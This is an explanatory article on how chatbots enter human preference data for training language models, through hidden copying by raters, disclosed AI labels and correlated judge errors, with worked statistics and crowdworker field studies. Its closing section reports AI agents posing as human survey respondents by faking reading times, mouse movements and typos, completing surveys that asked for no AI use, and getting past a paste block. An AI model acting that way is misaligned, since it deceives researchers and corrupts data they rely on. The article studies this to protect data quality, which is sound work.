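# AI-assisted and AI-simulated judgments in human preference data

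## How preference data are made and where a model can enter

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program trained on text to produce text, such as the one behind a chatbot. During pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, it learns to continue passages of text, but it is not yet good at answering questions or following requests. Developers then train it to do these things with much smaller datasets. Many of these consist of human judgments, in which people read two answers to the same request and record which they prefer. A preference dataset is a collection of such requests, answers and choices.

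Developers rely on these judgments because for many requests nobody can write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert calls the recorded choices a proxy for what people want. The proxy is useful to the extent that the choices are people's own, which has become harder to assume. A worker hired to write an example answer can ask a chatbot for one. Models write most of the answers that people compare, and some developers have a model do the comparing as well. It is therefore unclear how much the human judgments in these datasets now reflect the models that developers train on them.

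### One prompt through the pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference data central. OpenAI used it to turn its model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents the steps in unusual detail. The example here is one of the paper's sample prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which researchers wrote to resemble what customers typed.

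Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on a web page. The first version had no earlier version for customers to try, so OpenAI had its team of about 40 contractors write prompts. For some prompts, a contractor then wrote a demonstration, an example answer for the model to imitate. A demonstration for the career prompt would be five suggestions in the contractor's own words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

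The model trained in this way then produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Suppose the career prompt has two responses. Response A is five plain lines. Response B has a heading for each idea, a paragraph under each heading and an encouraging close. The rater, the person who judges, picks B, and that recorded choice is a preference label. The rater is not the person who wanted the advice, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the two may have different things in mind. Raters also differ among themselves. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

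From the labels developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the course that goes with his book, describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side is the probability that a rater who sees A and B under the same prompt will choose A. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses, one number each. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Since only the difference counts, adding ten points to every score would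 change nothing, and a score has no meaning as an absolute grade. (OpenAI set its zero by convention, at the average score of the contractors' demonstrations.)

To fit the scores, developers compute a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), for every label and adjust the reward model until the average penalty is small. If the reward model scores B one point above A and the rater chose B, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 1.31, and the adjustment raises A's score relative to B's. The calculation doesn't depend on who made the choice or how, so a verdict that the rater copied from a chatbot moves the scores by the same rule as one that a careful person reached alone. Where people and models both supply labels, the fitted scores reflect a mixture of their judgments.

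In the last step, the assistant answers a fresh set of prompts without human labels, about 31,000 in OpenAI's case. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that learned from demonstrations. The choice of B over A therefore affects answers to prompts that no rater has seen. If raters tend to like headings, the assistant will learn to use them in answers on many topics besides careers. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization. This method depends just as much on the labels, and it applies the same logistic comparison to the assistant's own probabilities of writing the chosen and the rejected response.

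Developers can also repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the improved assistant's answers. Lambert reports a common assumption that the best candidate answers are "on-policy", meaning they come from the model being trained or a closely related model.

### Where a model can enter

A contractor who has to invent a request can have a chatbot write it. Developers do this openly. For *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave a model short descriptions of imaginary people and had it write the opening message each might send. Requests from real people can also carry a model's influence. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of over 40,000 comparisons, takes its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of conversations between people and chatbots. People's requests depend partly on what they think a chatbot can do. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025)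 suggest in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that early ChatGPT users may have kept their non-English requests simple because the models of the time were weak. In longer conversations, the team also replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from other models. A user's follow-up message then comes after a reply the user never read and may not fit it, although the team checked about a hundred such conversations and judged the unnatural ones rare.

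An annotator asked for a demonstration could simply paste the career prompt into a chatbot and hand in the result without saying so. Developers also use model-written demonstrations openly. For the chat portion of its training data, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an automated process in which the model GLM-5 wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and GLM-5 then played the user to continue the conversation. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports that its expert annotators could write an answer from scratch or edit one from a model, and that the platform logged what they did.

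Models are most plainly present in the candidate responses. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from 17 models, with two different models answering each prompt. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset is one of the exceptions. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as 385,000 pairs of comments that people wrote on Reddit, each labelled with the comment Reddit users favoured. At the other extreme, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built some pairs by inducing a stronger model to write a bad answer and pairing it with a good answer from a weaker model. The way these pairs are made determines the label, so no rater has to choose. When models write both options, a rater can only choose between the answers they offer. For example, a rater who thinks the honest advice is to change careers cannot express that by choosing between two responses that don't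 mention it.

A model can influence the label in several ways. The rater may paste A and B into a chatbot and submit its verdict. The rater may instead see a model's suggestion before deciding. The rater still makes the choice, but anchoring, the influence of what a person sees first on their later judgment, can shift it. Even a rater who consults nothing during the task may judge by standards formed over months of chatbot use. B's headings may look right to this rater because chatbots answer that way, or a plain answer they would once have accepted may now fall below their acceptance threshold, the minimum quality they consider good enough.

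Finally, a developer may deliberately replace the human rater with a model. An AI label is a preference label produced by a model and recorded as such. Wang and colleagues list UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, as public datasets in which GPT-4 replaced human annotators. A developer can also give the model a simulated persona, instructing it to judge as a particular person would, such as a 50-year-old nurse who is tired of her job. In Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline, the personas wrote the requests instead, and a separate model without a persona judged each pair by voting 32 times. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how the judgments of role-played specialists compare with those of real ones.

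Models replace human annotators largely because they cost less. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30, against roughly one cent for a fully synthetic one on everyday helpfulness. In their training runs, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness only at $13,000, for two of the three models they trained, and never did so on summarization. A model judged the results. On a sample of 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. This agreement is tolerable support for the ranking, but it does not rule out that the judge and the models that made the synthetic data share preferences.

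### Disclosed and hidden use

When a dataset identifies its AI labels, later users can exclude them, give them less weight or study their faults. Wang and colleagues can object that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it because UltraFeedback and Nectar were released with their GPT-4 labels disclosed. Hidden model use means that text or labels produced by a model are recorded as a person's own, so later users cannot tell from the record which items to filter out.

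The raters for HelpSteer3-Preference could use a search engine but no LLM tools, and the guidelines forbade them to copy AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues say that the two companies that supplied the raters, Scale AI and Translated, took "several measures" against LLM use, which gives outsiders little to assess. High agreement among raters does not show that they followed these rules, because raters who all consulted the same chatbot would also agree closely. The dataset's agreement statistic is 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but the team computed it after keeping only the three most similar judgments on each item and dropping items where even those diverged widely.

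Raters whose standards were formed by using chatbots do not fit on either side of this division. They have broken no rule, have nothing to declare, and give labels that are sincerely their own. Disclosure alone is therefore too narrow a test of whether a dataset still carries a human signal.

### Would the data differ with another model, or none?

A more useful test is whether the dataset would be different if another model, or no model, had been used. If not, the model's involvement does not harm the data, even if it breaks a rule. When a rater chooses B unaided and then has a chatbot polish the written justification, the preference label stays the same. Copying a chatbot's verdict damages the data only on items where the rater would have chosen differently.

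The test needs a baseline, because human labels vary even when no model is involved. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate course judge 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, with two people on each item. The two could also answer "no preference", and they gave the same answer only 59% of the time. When the same annotators rated each response separately, their ratings matched their direct choice in only 60% of cases. A single label that changes when the model is removed is therefore weak evidence that the model influenced it. Showing influence requires a shift across many items that is larger than a change of rater or question format would produce.

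Dsouza and Kovatchev also had LLMs label the same items. The models' preferences correlated moderately with the human ones, but matched them poorly on how much better the preferred response was. The models also agreed with one another more than people did. This last finding suggests that the two halves of the test, swapping the model and removing it, can give different results. If several models have similar preferences, swapping one for another will hardly change the labels, even though removing the models could change them a great deal. A developer who tried only the swap might then conclude that the model makes no difference.

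Some practices fail the test by design. If another model had answered the career prompt, A and B would be different texts, and developers who collect on-policy data want the data to depend on the model in this way. Failing the test therefore shows that the data reflect the model, but not whether that is a problem. The test is hard to apply to standards that raters formed by using chatbots, because no experimenter can remove a rater's past year of chatbot conversations. Researchers have to compare people who differ in their exposure, or add some exposure and measure its effect.

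### How little outsiders can check

Running the test on the data behind a commercial assistant would require access to that data. Lambert states that as of 2026 no open model has human preference data that are fully open and "released with the methods used to collect it". He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer sets as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. In his lecture slides, he says more softly that very few open models meet the standard and gives HelpSteer as the best example.

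NVIDIA comes close to full disclosure of its preference data. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on HelpSteer3, a synthetic safety set, and part of a public collection of votes from Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Much of this data is open to inspection, and Wang and colleagues published their annotation guidelines and the countries their raters worked in. But outsiders cannot see how the suppliers policed raters' use of chatbots, and the public sets soon stop covering all the preference data used in training, since the blend in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) includes newly collected data.

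Contracts with data suppliers are another cause, alongside secrecy. Their default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data, according to Lambert, who commissioned human data while at Hugging Face. A small contract costs about $500,000. He also says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that outsiders cannot check whether a trained assistant reflects the instructions its raters received.

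Outside researchers therefore cannot search a leading laboratory's labels for copied verdicts, or have fresh raters redo a sample under supervision. They have to use substitutes, such as crowdworkers (people paid by the task through an online platform), older public datasets, public voting sites and volunteers in experiments. These sources can show that a model can alter human judgments, and how often it does so in the group studied. Researchers could apply that rate to a laboratory's own dataset only if they knew that its raters, pay and controls were similar, and laboratories mostly do not publish those details either. This lack of information also weakens any assurance that the laboratories' data are clean.

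## The statistics of mixing human and model labels

Suppose that a share λ of the labels in a preference dataset come from a model and the rest from people. For one pair of responses, let p_H be the rate at which people prefer A, and p_M the rate at which the model prefers A. The dataset will then show A preferred at the rate

q = (1 − λ)p_H + λp_M

This is a weighted average of the two rates. It applies to both disclosed AI labels and hidden model use, but with hidden use the developer doesn't know λ. Researchers have measured λ only for some groups of crowdworkers, so the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

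### How a minority of labels reverses a preference

In this example, the career prompt has two new answers, a page-long A and a one-paragraph B. People prefer A 40% of the time. The model prefers A 90% of the time, perhaps because it favours long answers, a known bias of LLM judges. If the model supplies 30% of 1,000 labels on this pair, A gets 280 of the 700 labels from people and 270 of the 300 from the model. The total for A is 550, so q = 0.55. Most of the recorded labels favour A, even though people supplied 70% of them and mostly preferred B.

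The reward model learns the same reversal. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the average penalty on this pair is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope is σ(d) − q, so the penalty is smallest where σ(d) = q, which gives d = ln(q/(1 − q)). With human labels alone, d would be ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, but with the mixed labels it is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ +0.20.

The size of this change matters as well as its sign. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard formulation of the last training step, in which a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, a change of Δ in the reward gap multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(Δ/β). Here Δ is about 0.61, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.8 if β is 1 and 3.4 if β is 0.5.

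To find the share at which the majority flips, set q to 0.5 and solve for λ:

λ* = (0.5 − p_H)/(p_M − p_H)

In the example this is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so any model share above 20% reverses the recorded majority. If people and the model favour the same response, no model share reverses it. The threshold depends on how divided people are. With p_M still at 0.9, it is 11% when p_H is 0.45, 33% when p_H is 0.3, and 50% when p_H is 0.1. OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If they were split to the same degree on every pair, the split would be about 84 to 16, and a model that chose the minority's response 90% of the time would have to supply about 46% of the labels to reverse the majority. Real pairs vary, and where people are nearly evenly split, a much smaller model share would reverse the majority.

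### Why prevalence does not measure damage

Subtracting p_H from both sides of the mixture formula gives the shift that the model causes:

q − p_H = λ(p_M − p_H)

If p_M = p_H, the shift is zero on average for any λ, even if every rater copied from a chatbot. A 30% share of labels from a model that differs from people by two percentage points moves the recorded rate by 0.6 points, while a 5% share from a model that differs by 50 points moves it by 2.5 points. Knowing that a third of raters use chatbots is therefore not enough to estimate the damage without also measuring how the chatbots' verdicts differ from the raters' own.

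Xia and colleagues likewise state that, for disclosed AI labels, bias arises wherever the AI's preference rate differs from the human rate. They also warn that adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled set does not in general remove the bias. In the example, combining 1,000 human labels with 9,000 from the model gives a q of 0.85, still far from the human rate of 0.4. Their estimators use the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it, which requires knowing which labels are human.

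Making p_M equal p_H is also harder than it may appear. A model set to answer deterministically gives the same answer to a pair every time, so its rate is 0 or 1, while people often split. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and the model always picks A. The model agrees with the majority, but at λ = 0.3 the recorded rate rises from 0.6 to 0.72 and the fitted gap from 0.41 to 0.94. The order is still right, but the mixed labels exaggerate how much people agree.

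Nor is it enough to check one pair at a time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model does not receive as input. Their examples include a rater's income, the day of the week, and whether raters were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Whether a person or a chatbot produced the label fits the definition equally well. They prove that a reward model fitted to such pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average rate at which a response beats the alternatives. (The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for every response.)

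Model labels on one pair of responses can therefore change the ranking of another pair. Suppose human and model labels both favor response B over response A 55% of the time. Human labels split evenly between A and C, and between B and C. Model labels also split evenly between B and C, but they favor A over C 90% of the time. With human labels alone, B's average win rate is 0.525 and A's is 0.475. If the model supplies 30% of the labels for each pair, A's average rises to 0.535 while B's stays the same, so A ranks above B even though human and model labels favor B over A at the same rate.

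### Why shared errors are worse than noise

Developers can tolerate a good deal of carelessness from raters. If raters who flip a coin replace the model in the first example, the recorded rate becomes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43, and the fitted gap shrinks from −0.41 to −0.28. Coin-flipping moves the rate towards one half but cannot move it past, so B still wins if the developer collects enough labels. With the model in the mixture, collecting more labels makes A more likely to win. The majority of 101 independent draws at q = 0.55 favours A about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 draws does so almost always.

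Model labels cause a further problem when several raters judge the same item. Developers collect several judgments hoping that the other raters will outvote one rater's mistake, which works only if the mistakes are reasonably independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors across items, where an error is a departure from the verdict most people would reach. At ρ = 0, one rater's error gives no information about another's, and at ρ = 1 they err on the same items.

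*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of what correlation costs.

 The average of n yes/no votes, each with variance p(1 − p), has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of independent votes would have the same variance if their number were

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of raters. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* applies it to a model's repeated attempts at one problem, but the algebra is the same for people. Ten raters at ρ = 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7. A hundred count as about 3.3, and adding more raters cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3.

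Hidden copying produces such a correlation even when the chatbot is as good as the raters. Suppose each rater copies the same chatbot verdict with probability λ and otherwise judges independently, and the chatbot errs as often as people do. Two raters share a source of error only when both copy, which happens with probability λ², so ρ = λ². At λ = 0.3, ρ is 0.09 and ten raters count as only about 5.5 independent ones, although the expected average of their labels is unchanged.

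Majority voting cannot fix this, because it counts copies as separate opinions. If five raters each copy with probability 0.3, at least three of them copy on about 16% of items, and the chatbot's verdict becomes the majority label on those items whatever the other raters think. Some quality filters could make the problem worse. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the three most similar judgments, so if three raters had copied one verdict, the filter would tend to keep the copies and discard the judgments that disagreed.

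### How strongly models' errors correlate

Using several different models, or relying on raters who use different chatbots, may not avoid the problem, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already judged. Taking the human majority as correct, the mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, against about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

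Judging sentence relations is quite different from judging chatbot responses, but Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer. The correlation there was 0.44, and the effective number was 2.0. More elaborate ways of combining the votes didn't help much. Across the four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an ideal panel with independent votes.

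Larger panels reach the limit that the formula predicts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied about two effective votes when there was a single right label. When the aim was to recover how people's labels were split, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 independent human draws, depending on the task. A correlated panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping, reports only about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, but the panel outperformed each of its members.

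Li and colleagues also distinguish a panel's constant offset from the human proportions and the fluctuations that its members share. The correlation ρ measures only the fluctuations. If every judge favoured long answers by the same amount on every item, their errors could be uncorrelated and the panel would still be biased. The panel's average can therefore be wrong even when its effective number is high.

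Better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the one third expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched.

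How much of this is due to the models is less certain. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same leaderboard, adjusting for question difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. But their method infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a question can be rated as hard only because the models share a weakness. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models looked uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. Kohli instead measured difficulty by human disagreement, which explained at most about a third of his accuracy gap.

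The dispute matters little for counting effective votes, because errors that coincide don't cancel, whatever their cause. It does matter for comparing models with people, who also err together on hard items. Kohli estimates that human panels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice the figure for models. That estimate is probably too high, because he drew ten simulated raters from the pooled human answers, which makes them independent on each item by construction.

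Correlation among models spreads to human labels only if people adopt the models' verdicts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this on the forecasting site Metaculus. Three models' forecasting errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, he detected no shift towards the models after adjusting for the crowd's general movement towards the truth. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and Metaculus forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The result is weak evidence about whether crowdworkers paid by the task copy models.

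### Shared shifts without a chatbot

Raters' judgments can also shift together when no model is involved. A 2026 hypothesis is that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the recorded rate rises by fδ. This is the same mixture formula, with these raters in place of the model. At f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap rises from zero to about 0.12.

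Such raters may work for the same supplier, on the same schedule and with the same material, so their judgments may be correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation ρ within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift of three points, but makes it much harder to detect. The margin of error on an even split is about 3 points with 1,000 independent raters and about 14 points with 48.

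The proposal sets out an audit procedure and five testable predictions but does not establish that the bias exists. Its values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference ranking. The most direct test would check whether raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. That requires records of individual raters' work, which companies keep private. The proposed pilot study would use public models instead. It could show that a model's answers have the predicted emotional style, but not that strained raters caused it.

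## Field measurements of crowdworkers using language models

Several teams have tried to estimate something like λ, the share of labels that come from a model, among crowdworkers. Most recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks, or on Prolific, a platform for academic research. They mainly studied written answers, so their figures apply only indirectly to preference labels.

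### What logs and classifiers can detect

A script on the task page can record keystrokes, copying, pasting, mouse clicks and switches to another browser tab. Pasting is the most useful sign of chatbot use, because the easiest way to use a chatbot is to copy the question into it and paste the reply back. But a copy or paste alone is weak evidence. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, a 2026 paper on hidden model use in experiments, describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may have been looking up a term or writing in a separate editor.

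In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a stricter rule. They flagged participants who copied a passage of at least ten words from the survey and pasted one of similar length from elsewhere. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once per open-ended question, since a person can give a chatbot a screenshot without copying anything. The rule still misses people who retype a chatbot's reply, or who use screenshots for only a few answers.

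Other logs were less useful. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched tabs at least as often as there were open-ended questions. This agreed with their main classification for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 77%, because they suspected only 46 of 199 people of using language models. The suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

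To detect model use from the text of an answer, researchers collect answers that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, have a model answer the same questions, and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier can miss model answers that the worker edited or that came from a different model or an unusual prompt, and it can wrongly flag people who write like a chatbot. Researchers usually know its accuracy only on model answers that they generated themselves.

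None of these field studies has an independent record of who used a model. Xu and Malkin tried to create one by randomly assigning 88 student volunteers to use a chatbot or not, but the students behaved differently from paid online workers. The methods also cannot distinguish workers who had a chatbot invent an opinion from those who had it correct their grammar.

### Summary writing in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of language model use among crowdworkers in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around the start of June 2023, they reran an older MTurk task in which workers condensed a medical paper's abstract to about 100 words for one dollar. They chose it partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They collected 46 usable summaries from 44 workers and trained a classifier on human summaries from the original study and 320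 ChatGPT summaries.

The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as model-made when the threshold was a model probability of 50%, and 15 (33%) when it was 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% therefore reflects only the choice of threshold. Sampling error is larger, and the confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

The paste logs gave the classifier some support. Workers had typed five summaries entirely in the answer box, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled ten as model-made. This is roughly what one would expect if workers were pasting chatbot output, but the numbers are small.

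The team then moved to Prolific with a larger sample. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave 168 workers the same kind of task with no instruction about chatbots, and estimated that 33–35% used one. Three weeks later they assigned 720 workers at random to nine conditions. Some workers received no request, some a hint to use their own words, and some a direct instruction not to use AI, with a warning about monitoring. The team combined each of these with one of three page designs: an ordinary page, the abstract shown as an image, or copying and pasting disabled. The classifier gave these estimates of model use:

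| Request | Ordinary page | Abstract as image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

No single measure reduced language model use by much. A direct request combined with either barrier lowered the estimated rate from about 28% to 16%. The hint had no clear effect of its own.

Veselovsky and colleagues also counted only the workers who finished implausibly fast or whose pasted text carried a pattern of blank lines from the ChatGPT page. By that standard, 10.9% of workers had used a model when the page was ordinary and made no request, and none had when it combined a direct request with a paste block. The zero is hard to interpret because blocking paste removes one of the two signs they were counting. They warn that barriers in general can reduce model use while making the remaining use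 harder to detect. The estimates of 10.9% and 27.6% for the same workers show how much the result depends on the method.

The suspected model summaries kept 40.1% of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information, against 31.2% for summaries labelled human. They were also more alike: on a measure of shared word sequences, summaries of the same abstract scored 45.6% if the classifier had labelled them model-made and 27.1% if it had labelled them human. This similarity comparison is partly circular, since a classifier trained to recognize ChatGPT's style will tend to pick out texts that resemble one another.

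Directly asking workers not to use language models also lowered keyword retention by 6.2% among summaries labelled human. Some workers may have put in less effort after the request. Alternatively, the "human" group on the unrestricted pages may have included undetected chatbot users, in which case part of the drop came from losing the model's help.

### Open-ended survey answers

Summarizing a medical abstract is a nearly ideal task for a chatbot. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) studied a more ordinary one, answering open-ended survey questions. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to classify whether each answer was AI-generated in four surveys from 2021 and three from 2023 and 2024. It flagged an average of 6% of answers in the older surveys, presumably all false positives, and 31% in the newer ones.

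The 31% figure depends on the detector. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the pre-ChatGPT answers and 54% of the later ones. To correct for false alarms, one can subtract the earlier rate from the later rate and divide by one minus the earlier rate. This gives estimates from about 20% to 32% for the four detectors the team tried. The correction assumes that a detector catches every model answer and has the same false-alarm rate on every survey. The second assumption looks doubtful, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's false-alarm rate on the older surveys ranged from 1% to 14%. The older and newer surveys also differed in topic and partly in where the researchers recruited participants.

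Zhang, Katoh and Pei also compared the answers with ones they had generated in advance. At a strict similarity threshold, this method flagged only 2–3% of the later answers. It finds answers very close to the pre-generated ones, so it will miss a worker who used another prompt. A figure of around 30% for open-ended answers is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the agreement with Veselovsky and colleagues might suggest.

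### One survey on two platforms in 2025

Xu and Malkin wrote a survey about privacy and drones that resembled research in their field, with multiple-choice and open-ended questions and checks of attention and comprehension. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 crowdworkers in the United States with approval rates above 98%. The survey had a short version that took about five minutes and paid $1.25, and a longer one that took ten minutes and paid $2.50.

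| Condition | Platform | Participants | Suspected model users |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Short survey | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Short survey | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Longer survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Copy-paste disabled | MTurk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The first four figures combine the paste rule with participants' own admissions, which added only two people on MTurk. The last figure comes from the researchers' reading of each response, because the paste rule could not work there. It is not directly comparable with the 83.7% above it.

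The samples were small, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. On Prolific, 4 of 50 participants were suspected of using a model, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. The 8% figure does not show that model use on Prolific had fallen since 2023, because the task was different and the strict count by Veselovsky and colleagues was already close, at 10.9%. On MTurk, 41% of participants came from closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together, and the 49 responses may represent fewer than 49 independent people.

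Before the survey, one Prolific group saw a page that explained why real opinions mattered and asked them to agree not to use AI. The number of suspected users fell from four to none, a drop that was not statistically significant. If 5% of people in this group had used a model, a sample of 50 would contain no users about 8% of the time. Xu and Malkin recommend the request anyway, since it takes little effort and makes the researchers' expectations clear. The longer survey did not increase suspected use, which goes against the idea that people turn to chatbots as they tire, at least over ten minutes.

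Disabling paste on MTurk made the data worse in a different way. About 29% of participants gave answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions, or wrote something irrelevant, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% or so had no keystroke record, which suggests that they had altered or disabled the script on the page. Some answers still looked like a chatbot's, including one participant's 72-word explanation of why they wanted to have dinner with the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it.

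The dinner question also shows how a model can replace opinions. When asked whom they would most like to dine with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist, and six of those 16 named Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants did so. The others most often named someone close to them, such as a grandmother or a friend. On a question about how drone operators should handle data, the suspected users covered a median of four themes, against one for the others, but their answers were worded more alike. They also asked for their data to be deleted less often (11% against 30%).

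Xu and Malkin identified suspected users mainly by pasting, so their finding that these users gave similar answers avoids the circularity of a text classifier. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific, so comparing the two groups also means comparing the platforms. The closely related internet addresses could also account for some of the similarity. Choosing Turing over a grandmother does look like a chatbot's answer, but the data do not show how much of the wider difference between the groups comes from models.

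### Software that takes the whole survey

The studies so far concern people who get help with their answers, but a person can also hand the entire task to an agent, a program that uses a model to read pages, click and type. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one using OpenAI's o4-mini. Each run began with an invented person's age, education, income and other details. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers, imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and made occasional typing mistakes.

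Westwood tested an AI agent 300 times on each of 20 standard attention checks. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined nearly all requests to do things that few people can, such as writing FORTRAN code. Such quality checks therefore cannot establish that a respondent is human. However, the experiment measured what an agent can do, and Westwood acknowledges that researchers lack a precise measure of how often fraudsters use one.

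Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than operating undetected on a platform. On a platform, an agent would need an account with a credible history and would have to pass checks on devices and on patterns across surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Their distinction between assisted people and autonomous agents is still useful because the two leave different traces.

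Xu and Malkin saw no sign of agents among their participants, who took the survey before such tools were widely available. In February 2026, they ran the Claude, Gemini and Perplexity browser agents on their survey 270 times in total. Gemini never completed it. When simply told to fill out the ordinary survey, Claude finished five of ten attempts and Perplexity finished all ten. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. When the survey asked participants to answer without AI, Claude refused all 30 times, while Perplexity completed seven of 30 runs. Disabling paste stopped Perplexity but not Claude, which entered text without triggering paste events.

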